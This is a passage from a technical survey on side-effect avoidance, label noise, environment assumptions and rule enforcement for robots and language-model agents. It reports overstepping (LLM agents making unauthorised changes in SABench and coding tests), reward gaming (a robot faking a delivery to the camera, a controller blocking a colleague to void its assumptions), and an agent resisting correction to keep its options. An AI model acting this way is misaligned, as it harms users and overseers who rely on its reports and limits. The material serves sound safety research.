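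In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested such a penalty in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for a task such as creating grey cells in marked areas. The reward ignores the fragile green patterns nearby, and a separate score measures how far these patterns end up from where they would have been without the agent. One agent lost reward for every cell that differed from its initial state. It did well on this score in three tasks where little changed by itself, although it earned less reward than other agents. In a fourth task, where new yellow cells kept appearing at random, it wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

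### Planning around other people's goals

In classical planning, a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a known initial state to a goal. Only the agent's actions change anything, so the initial state is a reasonable baseline for measuring side effects. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a *fluent side effect* as a fact whose truth value has changed by the end of the plan, although the goal didn't require the change ("fluent" is the planning term for a fact that can change). The paper extends the planning problem so that, after reaching the goal, the planner must check off every fact, at cost 0 if the fact is unchanged and cost 1 if it has changed. An ordinary cost-minimising planner can then find the plan with the fewest side effects.

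Counting changed facts is a crude measure of harm. Breaking a vase may change one fact, while moving three chairs changes three, so the plan with the fewest changes breaks the vase. Klassen and colleagues therefore also consider what other agents can still do. A plan has a *goal side effect* if another agent can no longer reach a goal it could reach before. It has a *policy side effect* if another agent's existing way of reaching a goal no longer works. A delivery robot that parks in a corridor and forces a colleague to take the stairs causes only a policy side effect. If it locks the only door to the colleague's destination, it causes both.

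In one example, a robot truck drives across a grid to a factory and leaks oil on every cell it touches. A beaver and a raccoon, which can't cross the oil, have three goals between them, such as reaching a tree. The truck can clean up to three cells.

| What the planner minimises | Changed facts | Blocked animal plans | Blocked animal goals | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond reaching the factory | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 s |
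| Changed facts | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| Blocked plans | not reported | 1 | not reported | 6.5 s |
| Blocked goals | not reported | not reported | 1 | 38.0 s |

Minimising the number of changed facts avoided four changes but helped none of the three animals, whereas planning for the animals' goals saved two of them. The second method accounts for the options others lose because the planner searches through what they could do next.

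The method needs a list of goals to protect, and Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that protecting those goals could make the robot disrupt goals that aren't on the list. The method also considers only what other agents can do immediately after the plan ends, not what they do while the robot is acting. It also needs a representation detailed enough to record side effects, such as whether a vase is broken. Planning models often lack the symbols for side effects because people write each model by hand for a single task.

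### Rewarding consideration for others

The same Toronto group, which also developed reward machines, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add a term to the agent's reward when it finishes in a state s′:

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward and γ is the discount factor. Each V is a guess at how well others can do from a given state, and P(V) is the probability of that guess. The numbers α₁ and α₂, which the paper calls *caring coefficients*, weight the agent's own reward and that of others, respectively.

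This version has no baseline, so the agent gains from helping others as well as from not harming them. A second version replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. The agent then loses reward for making others worse off but earns nothing extra for making them better off.

In one experiment, two agents must each build a box in a factory and leave. They act at the same time, so the first agent's objective is its own reward plus α₂ times the second agent's. The factory has one key, and an agent can leave the grid with it. The second agent follows a fixed policy.

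| Caring coefficient α₂ | What the first agent does | Its reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| between 0.011 and 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile if 90α₂ > 1, or α₂ > 1/90. Waiting lowers the first agent's reward by 8 more and raises the second's by 8, so it is worthwhile only if α₂ > 1. In this example, even a very small amount of consideration for the second agent prevents most of the damage, because the first agent gives up so little reward to avoid it.

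Larger coefficients can cause new side effects. In another example, an agent that cares a lot about someone's garden gives up 50 in reward to build a fence around it, which forces a third agent to take a longer path. The method also requires comparable rewards, but different agents may score their outcomes on very different scales. In some cases the agent has an incentive never to finish, because the penalty for harming others comes only at the end. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also leave open how to obtain a realistic distribution over what others want, which is a large part of the problem for a robot in an office.

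### Keeping future tasks possible

Two other methods avoid modelling people and protect the agent's own ability to do other things later. The thought is that a broken vase matters because someone may later want flowers in it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, imagine that the agent will get an unknown second task in the same environment. When it finishes the current one in state s, it receives the extra reward

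β · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach goal state i, and β sets the importance of future tasks. In a deterministic environment, Vᵢ(s) = γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to reach that state, and 0 if it can no longer get there. (Before the end, the agent receives the same reward multiplied by 1 − γ.) The experiments treat all states as equally likely goals, so nobody has to mention the vase. Breaking it rules out every goal state that contains an intact one.

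This reward creates an incentive to interfere. If a person eats a plate of sushi, every future task that involves the sushi becomes impossible, so the agent gains by taking the plate away first. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start. If the agent needs n steps to reach the goal and the imaginary agent needs n′, the reward is γ to the power of the larger number. Saving the sushi then earns the agent no reward, because the person would have eaten it if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this change removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments.

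They tested the idea in small grid worlds, counting interference or side effects per episode. In the Box environment, the agent has to push a box aside, and it can either do this harmlessly or wedge the box in a corner. In the Coins environment, boxes stand between the agent and two coins.

| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
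| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, do-nothing baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with a neural-network estimate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

A reward for reversibility fails in the last two environments because the task itself makes the starting state unreachable. The agent then loses the whole reward and has no reason to avoid further damage. The exact future-task method with a baseline has a perfect record, but it needed too much memory to run on even a three-coin version. The neural-network estimate ran on that version, with about one side effect per episode.

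*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) is a closely related method. It assigns the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalises each action a for changing how well the agent could do on them:

R(s, a) − λ · average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best expected future reward on auxiliary function i after taking action a in state s, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The baseline is a single step of inaction from the current state.

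In the vase example, the robot's choice of route depends on λ. Suppose there is one auxiliary function, "flowers in the vase", with a value of 0.8 while the vase is intact and 0 once it is broken, and the robot breaks the vase at step 4 of the short route. The penalty, discounted to the start, is 0.8 × 0.95⁴ × λ ≈ 0.65λ. The short route is worth 0.12 more than the long one, so if we ignore the small penalties for ordinary steps, the robot takes the long route and leaves the vase intact when λ is above about 0.19.

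But if only one of 100 auxiliary functions involves the vase, the average shrinks by a factor of 100 and λ has to be about 19. If an ordinary step then changes the auxiliary values by 0.03 on average, the penalty is 0.57, more than the 0.54 that the entire delivery is worth, so the robot stays where it is. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues found that the AUP agent stopped moving altogether when λ was too high.

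With a suitable λ, they got good results from a single auxiliary function, which they produced by training a neural network to compress the screen into one number. Across four tasks, the agent caused about 28%, 39%, 63% and 75% of the side effects of an agent trained on the task reward alone, and it earned less reward than that agent in only one task. They did not know why one arbitrary function works, or why using four or eight works worse.

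A known problem with the one-step baseline is that it can give an agent no incentive to prevent delayed harm from its earlier actions. Suppose a robot must open a door to leave the house, and a draught will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. Even if the penalty for opening the door includes the predicted breakage, the robot incurs that penalty whether or not it closes the door later. Once the door is open, inaction also leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with inaction from the start of the episode instead, where the door stays shut and the vase survives. That still requires a definition of "doing nothing", which is not always obvious, as in Amodei and colleagues' example of a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box.

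### Whose options?

Both future-task rewards and AUP protect what the agent itself can do. If a tall robot puts the stapler on a high shelf, neither method penalises it much, because the robot can still reach the stapler, but a shorter colleague cannot. Klassen and colleagues use an example like this to explain why they consider other agents' abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the same objection and gives priority to a constraint on harm to others, letting the agent pursue its own objective within that limit.

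An agent that protects its own options can work against the people in charge of it. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model side-effect avoidance as a game in which the agent learns its true objective only later. The best policy balances reward under the current best guess against the ability to pursue whichever objective turns out to be right. If the agent has a fixed chance p of learning the true objective at each step, the right weight for that ability is p/(1 − p). If learning it takes 20 steps on average, p is 0.05 and the weight is about 0.053. The model assumes that the agent will learn the objective whatever it does. But the researchers warn that in a shared environment, an agent that values its own options might prevent people from correcting it.

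More recent work tends to build these penalties into larger designs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a version of AUP in a ranked list of objectives, above the task and alongside a separate objective that keeps the off-switch accessible. In a strict ranking, the task only decides between actions that tie on every higher objective, so a robot whose every movement had some measurable impact would have to stand still. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary values with scores from several overseers and adjust λ during use, raising it after failures and lowering it after safe actions, so that the long-run failure rate meets a chosen target. This guarantee covers only failures that someone has defined and can observe, so breaking the vase doesn't raise λ if nobody checks it.

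### Authorised changes

For language-model agents that work with email, calendars and files, a "change nothing else" clause is easier to write, because the agent changes things only by calling tools and a log can record every call. *SABench*, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), has 201 office tasks, each with a goal condition and a separate set of authorised changes. *Collateral damage* is any logged change outside the authorised set, apart from a few bookkeeping entries. For example, if the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, also commenting on the linked internal ticket counts as collateral damage.

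In temporal logic, the requirement is G ¬unauthorised_change. The check covers only the agent's own actions, so a colleague's edit to the same calendar doesn't count against the agent and gives it no reason to interfere. The authorised set also includes changes nobody thought of, provided they go through a logged tool.

Eleven models reached the goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs, and 12.8% of these successful runs included an unauthorised change. The 12.8% figure includes 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, where the agent should ask a question before changing anything and the goal condition can therefore hold vacuously. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Success rates were a poor guide to which models stayed within bounds. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal about equally often (88.1% and 87.6%), but caused collateral damage in 7.5% and 23.9%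 of runs, respectively. Newer models have since overtaken both, so these rates may be out of date.

Coding agents overstepped far more often in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tested them on vague instructions for managing software infrastructure. On shared systems, such as those that control deployment and traffic, they exceeded the intended scope in 60–77% of cases, and their behavior barely changed with how much damage an error could do. The easiest remedy the paper identifies is for the user to name the exact resource to change.

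In a smaller SABench experiment, instructing agents to seek confirmation before acting also cut collateral damage by 52–71% for three models, but it lowered their goal completion by 13–17 percentage points. A benchmark that checked only goal completion would show that drop but not the reduction in damage. Training an agent to ask may also be difficult. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares several ways of training small models on examples of what not to do, and none taught a model to ask which contact the user meant.

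A set of authorised changes still depends on someone's judgement of what a request permits. Three human reviewers reached a clear majority on 78 changes, and that majority agreed with SABench on 72 of them. The reviewers were split on other changes. The check also does not cover the consequences of a permitted change. If a user asks an agent to cancel a meeting that another team was relying on, the cancellation is authorised and the run passes.

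## When labels or environment assumptions are wrong

SABench has reliable labels because software logs every tool call. A delivery robot has to work out from sensor readings whether the parcel is on the desk, and it will sometimes get this wrong. Its guarantees also depend on a description of the building and the people in it, and that description may be wrong too.

### One false alarm is enough

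Suppose a camera watches the desk and reports at every step whether a parcel is there. When the desk is empty, it wrongly reports a parcel 1% of the time, independently at each step. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one false report is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

One false report of d makes F d permanently true on the recorded trace. A monitor for F d would therefore report a delivery in 63% of these episodes even if the robot never left its charger. In the full delivery task, a false report of d before the pickup makes ¬d U p permanently false, so the robot fails the specification even if it goes on to deliver the parcel perfectly.

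Missed detections hardly matter for F d, because the parcel stays on the desk and the camera can detect it at many later steps. They matter much more for the wet-floor rule G ¬w, because the robot may cross a puddle in a single step. If the floor sensor misses water 10% of the time, one in ten of those crossings goes unrecorded.

Counting a delivery only after three reports in a row makes a false count unlikely if the camera's errors are independent. The chance of three consecutive false reports within 100 steps is then at most 98 × 0.01³, or about 0.0001. But a real camera's errors are often correlated. If a tissue box on the desk looks like a parcel, the camera will report a parcel at every step, and requiring even thirty reports in a row would not help.

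Even an accurate sensor produces many false alarms when the event is rare. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of an office grid with coffee machines on 2 of its 108 squares. The agent's coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both on squares with coffee and on squares without. If the agent is equally likely to be on any square, the probability that there really is coffee when the sensor fires is

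(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

About one detection in three is false, because there are so many more squares on which a false alarm can happen.

### What noise costs a trained agent

Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much label noise hurts agents trained on correct labels. They trained ten agents in each of two grid worlds with a correct reward machine, then corrupted the labels during testing. At each step, with a set probability, they removed one randomly chosen proposition from the label or replaced it with another.

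In CookieWorld, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and the agent has to find and eat it. In SymbolWorld, signs in the first room show which symbol to collect and sometimes which room to collect it from.

| Share of labels corrupted | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 92.0% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
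| 20% | 71.9% | 98.0% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

Noise lowers the success rate much less in SymbolWorld than in CookieWorld, but the failures are more worrying because the agents always collected a wrong symbol rather than running out of time. SymbolWorld's reward machine moves to a different state for each task as soon as the agent first sees the signs. If noise changes that one label, the machine stores the wrong task, and the agent carries it out even if every later label is correct. Random noise rarely changes that label, so the success rate stays high, but an attacker who could choose when to interfere would need to change only that one.

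### Errors the agent can bring about

Some labeling errors depend on what the robot does. Suppose the robot is holding the parcel 12 steps from the desk and 6 steps from a spot where it can hold the parcel up to the camera so that the parcel appears to be on the desk. If the reward machine gets its labels from the camera, faking the delivery this way earns the same reward as a real one. With a discount factor of 0.95, a real delivery is worth 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54 and a fake one is worth 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74, so the optimal policy is to fake the delivery.

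The theorems about automata and rewards still hold in this example, but for the detector's labels rather than the true ones. Let L be the true labelling function and L̂ the detector. For any policy π, let δ(π) be the probability that exactly one of a run's two traces, the L-trace or the L̂-trace, satisfies the formula. The probability of satisfying the formula under L̂ then differs from the probability under L by at most δ(π).

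An engineer can estimate δ by comparing the camera's reports with a human observer's, but the estimate applies only to the policy that controlled the robot during the comparison. δ could be 0.001 when a person steers the robot and 1 for the trained policy that holds the parcel up to the camera. Training on the detector's labels favours any behaviour that makes the detector report success, so it can turn a rare error into a common one.

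Training in a simulator avoids this incentive because the simulator can compute the reward from the true state. But the deployed robot still has to estimate its own progress, and it can influence that estimate. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies a mining robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, where the episode ends. The robot receives a reward of 1 only if it actually has gold, and loses 0.05 for each move. It can't tell gold from a less valuable mineral, so it relies on an estimate of how likely each square is to contain gold.

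One way to use such estimates is *thresholding*, which treats a proposition as true if its probability is at least 0.5. This works as long as the estimate for every square is on the correct side of the threshold. In the version of the example in Li, Chen and colleagues' *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), a nearby square contains only iron pyrite but has an estimated 0.6 probability of containing gold, so the robot often digs there and takes the worthless ore straight to the depot.

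*Independent belief updating* instead keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine and treats every label as new evidence. If the robot digs in a square that it estimates has a 0.3 chance of containing gold, its belief that it has gold rises to 0.3. A second dig in the same square raises it to 0.51, and k digs raise it to 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 97% after ten. The correct value stays at 0.3, because either every dig in that square yields gold or none does. In both papers, the robot learned to dig in the same square over and over. The false belief brought no extra reward, since the reward in training was correct, but a policy whose only inputs are the robot's position and this belief cannot distinguish ten digs in a poor square from a few digs in several promising ones.

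Two larger environments produced similar failures. In one, a car must collect a package and return home without running a red light, but its only camera faces forwards. If the light is green more often than red, thresholding labels a car reversing through the junction as not having run a red light. The agent learned to drive through in reverse. In the other, a cleaning robot must make sure three kitchen chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot can check only by entering the kitchen. Independent updating raises its belief that a given chore has been done to 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps outside the kitchen, or 98% after ten steps, and the robot often stayed in the foyer instead of checking.

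In the mining example, the robot only needs to update its belief the first time it digs in each square. That requires a list of separate squares, which a robot with camera images doesn't have. Both papers therefore train a neural network with memory to predict the reward machine's state from the whole history, so it can learn which labels are linked. In the 2024 paper's four environments, agents with this kind of estimate did about as well as agents that could see the true labels.

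The network needs correctly labeled training data and works for only one reward machine. Li and colleagues also warn that the network may be inaccurate for transitions that rarely occur in the data. Violations of a safety rule are often among these rare transitions.

### Learning the task itself from noisy labels

Parac and colleagues drop the requirement for correct labels during training, and their method also learns the reward machine instead of getting it from a designer. It samples possible label sequences from the noisy readings and searches for a simple machine that accounts for most of them. It makes three assumptions:

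- The probability of each proposition depends only on the reading of its own sensor.
- The agent knows with certainty when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded.
- Success earns 1, irreparable failure earns −1, and everything else earns 0.

The experiments set the noise so that a detection was correct with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.8. Even the 0.8 setting involves little sensor noise. By the same calculation as for the coffee sensor, a detection of something on 2 of 108 squares is correct 80% of the time only if the sensor is right about 99.5% of the time.

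In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first events in each task were noisy. On two office tasks, fetching coffee and fetching coffee and mail, the method matched agents given a correct handwritten machine at every noise level. When the agent had to visit four locations in order, the method succeeded at the 1 and 0.9 settings but did worse at 0.8 because of one difficult set of maps. An earlier method that assumes perfect labels did well on these tasks without noise but much worse with it.

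At the 0.8 level, performance was high for sequences of up to three locations, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. If each required detection is correct with probability 0.8, all of them are correct in 51% of three-location runs but only 33% of five-location runs, so the method has fewer correctly labeled runs to learn from.

When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the correct handwritten one. Episodes in these experiments also end when the agent's belief that the task is over reaches 0.5. With the handwritten machine, small probabilities of a false alarm added up and ended episodes too early, while with the learned machine they added up more slowly. A specification that is correct for perfect labels can therefore be a poor choice when labels are noisy.

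The method uses independent updating, so it has the same weakness as the mining robot. An agent that stays on one square while its coffee sensor keeps firing raises its belief that it has coffee from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, without learning anything new. Parac and colleagues report that this weakness had little effect in their experiments.

The assumption that the agent knows whether it succeeded is harder to satisfy outside a simulator, though it is reasonable if a person checks each delivery. If the success signal comes from the desk camera instead, the robot can again earn the reward by holding up the parcel.

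### Making the assumption false

Many tasks are impossible in some environments. If a colleague stands in a narrow corridor forever, no robot can get past. Designers therefore often write a specification as A → G, where A is an assumption about the environment and G is the guarantee that the agent must provide if A holds. (G is a whole formula here, not the operator "always".) An agent can satisfy this specification vacuously by making A false.

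Suppose a robot and a colleague want to go through the same corridor in opposite directions, and there is no room to pass. Let q mean "the colleague has reached the printer at the other end" and d mean "the parcel is on the desk". The designer assumes that the colleague eventually gets through, and writes F q → F d. There are four possible outcomes:

| What happens | F q | F d | F q → F d | Cooperative score |
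|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot lets the colleague pass, then delivers | true | true | true | 1 |
| The robot parks in the corridor forever | false | false | true | 0 |
| The colleague passes, but the robot never delivers | true | false | false | 0.25 |
| The colleague never comes, and the robot delivers | false | true | true | 0.75 |

In the second row, the robot satisfies the specification by blocking the colleague whose movement it was supposed to rely on. Learning from rewards can make the problem worse. If attempting the delivery satisfies the specification in 95% of the runs in which the colleague gets through, while parking in the colleague's way always satisfies it, then parking has the highest satisfaction probability.

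*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) uses the values in the last column to show a more sensible order of preference. Only the order of the numbers matters. Blocking ranks last, whereas under the plain implication it is as good as delivering.

In *reactive synthesis*, a program builds a controller directly from a formula. It treats the task as a game and looks for a strategy that makes the formula true whatever the environment does. Any such strategy counts as correct, and tools do find blocking strategies.

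*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) demonstrates this with two robots in a maze of two rows and three columns. Each robot has to keep travelling between two opposite corners, and walls force both through the middle column. The first robot's specification assumes that the second keeps reaching its own corners. Slugs, a standard tool, produced a controller that makes the first robot wait until the second moves to the upper row, then enter the second robot's lower corner and stay there forever. If the second robot is slow to start, the first parks in the middle column instead. Either way, the second robot can no longer keep reaching its corners as the specification assumes, so the first has no further obligations.

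### What the remedies rule out

Bloem and colleagues discuss a stricter reading of the implication, in which the controller must keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. In their example, a controller must grant every request at the next step. The specification assumes that requests never stop coming and that no new request arrives before the controller has granted the last one. A controller that never grants anything makes it impossible for the environment to meet both assumptions. The stricter reading rules this out because the controller breaks its guarantee one step after the first request, before the environment has broken any assumption.

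If the guarantee only requires a grant eventually, the loophole reappears, because no finite delay violates a liveness guarantee. F d is also a liveness guarantee, so the stricter reading does not stop the corridor robot from parking.

Another remedy is to repair the assumption. A specification is *well-separated* if the controller can't escape its guarantees by preventing the environment from satisfying its assumptions. In the corridor example, let b mean "the robot is in the corridor". The designer could try to weaken the assumption to

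(G F ¬b) → F q,

"if the corridor is free of the robot infinitely often, the colleague gets through". A robot that parks forever no longer makes the assumption false, so it has to deliver. But it can leave the corridor for one step at a time and return before the colleague has got through. The corridor is then free infinitely often and the colleague never arrives, so the assumption is false again. A better version is

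(F G ¬b) → F q,

Suppose the environment assumption is "if the robot eventually stays out of the corridor for good, the colleague gets through". The robot can't make this false by blocking the corridor, whether permanently or on and off. It can still do its job by staying out of the way until the colleague has passed.

In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) checked 79 specifications and report that mistakes like this are common. GR(1) is a fragment of LTL for which synthesis is relatively fast. Its assumptions and guarantees consist of safety properties and "infinitely often" properties. Their tools show how a controller could force the environment to violate its assumptions, and find a minimal set of assumptions responsible for the problem. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) goes further and defines environment assumptions so that the agent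 cannot make them false.

Another approach leaves the formula unchanged and restricts the controller. Majumdar and colleagues require a *non-conflicting* strategy: whatever has happened under the strategy, there must still be some way for the environment to fulfil its liveness assumptions. This rules out both kinds of blocking in the maze, and their algorithm produces a controller that lets the second robot through. No LTL formula can express the non-conflict requirement, just as none can express the requirement that a reset always remains possible. The algorithm's worst-case running time grows at the same rate as that of ordinary GR(1) synthesis, although the ordinary algorithm was faster on their maze benchmarks.

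But "some way" may be an impractical one. Suppose the corridor robot moves aside only after the colleague has walked up to it and back ten times. The colleague could always do this, so the strategy is non-conflicting, but a real colleague would probably give up. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their example, if the second robot has to return to its lower corner to recharge before it can reach the upper one, the new controller may still block it, because the model does not include the battery.

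*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) also presents a way to synthesise controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even when the specification would allow them to. It adds quick checks that detect specifications that allow this.

None of this determines what the agent should do when an assumption fails for some other reason. Bloem and colleagues describe an air-traffic control program that has to work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane appears, the program has satisfied its specification whatever it does next, so it may stop serving planes altogether. A non-conflicting strategy can do this too, since the program didn't cause the extra arrivals.

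Some synthesis methods address this by requiring the controller to keep its guarantees despite up to k violations of the safety assumptions, provided it has enough time to recover afterwards. Others limit violations of the guarantees in proportion to violations of the assumptions, so that one extra plane might cause delays but not a shutdown. Bloem and colleagues list four goals for a controller: to be correct when the assumptions hold, to do as well as possible when they don't, to keep trying when success isn't certain, and to help the environment meet the assumptions. None of the approaches they reviewed in 2014 achieved all four.

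### When the model does not match the world

A proof that a policy satisfies a formula with some probability is a proof about a model. How much of it carries over depends on the size of the model's errors and the length of the run. Suppose the model has the right states and labels, but some of its transition probabilities are slightly wrong. For every state and action, the model and the real building disagree by at most ε about the probability of any set of next states. We can then pair up runs of the model and runs of the building so that they stay identical for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a formula whose verdict is certain after n steps, the two satisfaction probabilities therefore differ by at most

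1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is about 0.10 for 100 steps and 0.63 for 1,000 steps. For infinite runs, the bound is 1, which is trivial. The error can be this large. If the corridor never floods in the model but actually floods with probability 0.001 per step, a policy proved to satisfy G ¬w with certainty stays dry for 1,000 steps only 37% of the time.

The bound also requires the model to contain every state that matters, and no value of ε accounts for a battery the model leaves out. A specification learned from data can also omit something that matters. Parac and colleagues describe a coffee task in a building where the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine. Their method would learn that the task is just to reach the office, which is correct for every run the building allows. If someone later opened a second door to the office, the learned specification would reward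 the agent for arriving without coffee.

Bloem and colleagues recommend different levels of trust for different parts of a system. A component built by a synthesis tool is correct by construction, while one written by a person deserves trust but may contain errors. They advise scepticism about assumptions that concern physical surroundings or human operators, and the assumption in the corridor example concerns both.

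An engineer can at least monitor some assumptions during operation, such as "fewer than 100 planes at once". Like any "eventually" requirement, "the colleague eventually gets through" needs a deadline before anyone can monitor it. If the designer changes it to "the colleague gets through within five minutes of the robot clearing the corridor", the robot can call a person for help when the time runs out instead of waiting forever.

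## Temporal rules enforced on language-model agents

A language-model agent in customer service acts by calling *tools*, which are functions that look up an order, cancel it or issue a refund. The software around the agent receives each call before it runs, so a monitor can block a call instead of only reporting a violation afterwards. The trace is the list of calls so far, with their inputs and outputs and any relevant facts from the tools' databases, such as who placed an order.

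*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor of this kind called Agent-C. One of its rules requires a shop's service agent to authenticate a customer before reading the details of an order. In one test, a customer asked to return a digital camera and gave the order number. An agent supervised by DynaGuard, a second language model that judges each call against the written policy, read the order straight away and disclosed its contents. Agent-C refuses the call to read the order until the agent has looked up the customer.

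### Checking a call before it runs

The authentication rule has the form "before get_order_details, find_user_id_by_email", with some conditions on the data. Agent-C translates it into first-order logic, where it means that for every step t at which the agent reads an order, there is an earlier step t′ at which it looked up a customer by email, and

- the lookup found a customer,
- that customer owns the order requested at step t, and
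- the order exists.

In symbols, this is

∀t (read(t) → ∃t′ < t (lookup(t′) ∧ found(t′) ∧ owner(t) = result(t′) ∧ exists(t))).

For a single order, let r mean "the agent reads this order" and a mean "a lookup returns this order's owner". The rule is then ¬r W a, the same form as the delivery robot's weak ordering clause. The first-order version covers every order number and compares data from two calls. Plain LTL would need separate atomic propositions for each order.

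When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C does the following:

1. It reads the facts that the rules mention, such as the order's owner, from the tools' databases.
2. It adds the proposed call to the end of the trace.
3. It asks Z3, an automatic solver for logical formulas, whether any continuation of this trace would satisfy all the rules.
4. If so, the call runs. If there is no such continuation, or Z3 fails to find an answer, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

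The third step tests whether the new trace is a bad prefix. If the agent's first call reads an order, no continuation can add an earlier customer lookup, so Agent-C discards the call. If the agent then looks up the customer and the lookup returns the order's owner, Agent-C allows the same read.

How Agent-C regenerates a rejected call depends on its access to the model. With an open-weight model, it has the probabilities of the possible next words, so it rewinds to the start of the call and samples again, with a penalty on the choice it rejected. Commercial models don't expose all these probabilities, so Agent-C prompts them again for a complete new call. After a fixed number of failures, it gives the model an error message listing the possible reasons. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, obeyed every rule with both methods, but its success rate on ordinary retail tasks was 42.1% with rewinding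 and 36.5% with prompting again.

The rule language has five basic constructs:

| Construct | Example | When a violation becomes certain |
|---|---|---|
| Before | read a file only after opening it | at the forbidden call |
| Forall | never delete a certain folder | at the forbidden call |
| After | close every file after opening it | at the end of the run |
| Seq | use a resource and later dispose of it | at the end of the run |
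| Exists | create a certain record at some point | at the end of the run |

Agent-C can enforce the first two, which are safety properties, just by refusing calls. For the other three, it can check at the end whether the agent has met its obligations, but it can't make the agent meet them. If the agent stops with a file still open, Agent-C marks the run as ending in an error. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally satisfies the rules, but the theorem doesn't cover runs that end in an error.

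The guarantee also assumes that nothing else changes the tools' data while the agent is working. Suppose a rule allows the agent to cancel only orders that haven't shipped. If the warehouse ships an order between the check and the cancellation, Agent-C will have approved a call that breaks the rule.

### Obeying the rules and finishing the task

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a shop or airline customer. They used its 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and added 34 adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. *Conformance* is the share of runs that obey the policy, and *utility* is the share that obey it and complete the task.

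Across all the tasks, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Utility rose much less, from 71.8% to 75.2% and from 66.1% to 70.6%. The results for ordinary tasks show where the gains were:

| Tasks and model | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
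| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

(Weighting these results by the number of tasks gives a utility with Agent-C of about 69% for Claude and 64% for GPT-5, so the higher overall figures must come from a different kind of average.)

On the airline tasks, Claude broke a rule in 30% of runs without Agent-C. Agent-C prevented all of these violations, but utility rose by only 1.5 percentage points. In most of the runs where Claude had broken a rule, it now obeyed the rules but failed the task.

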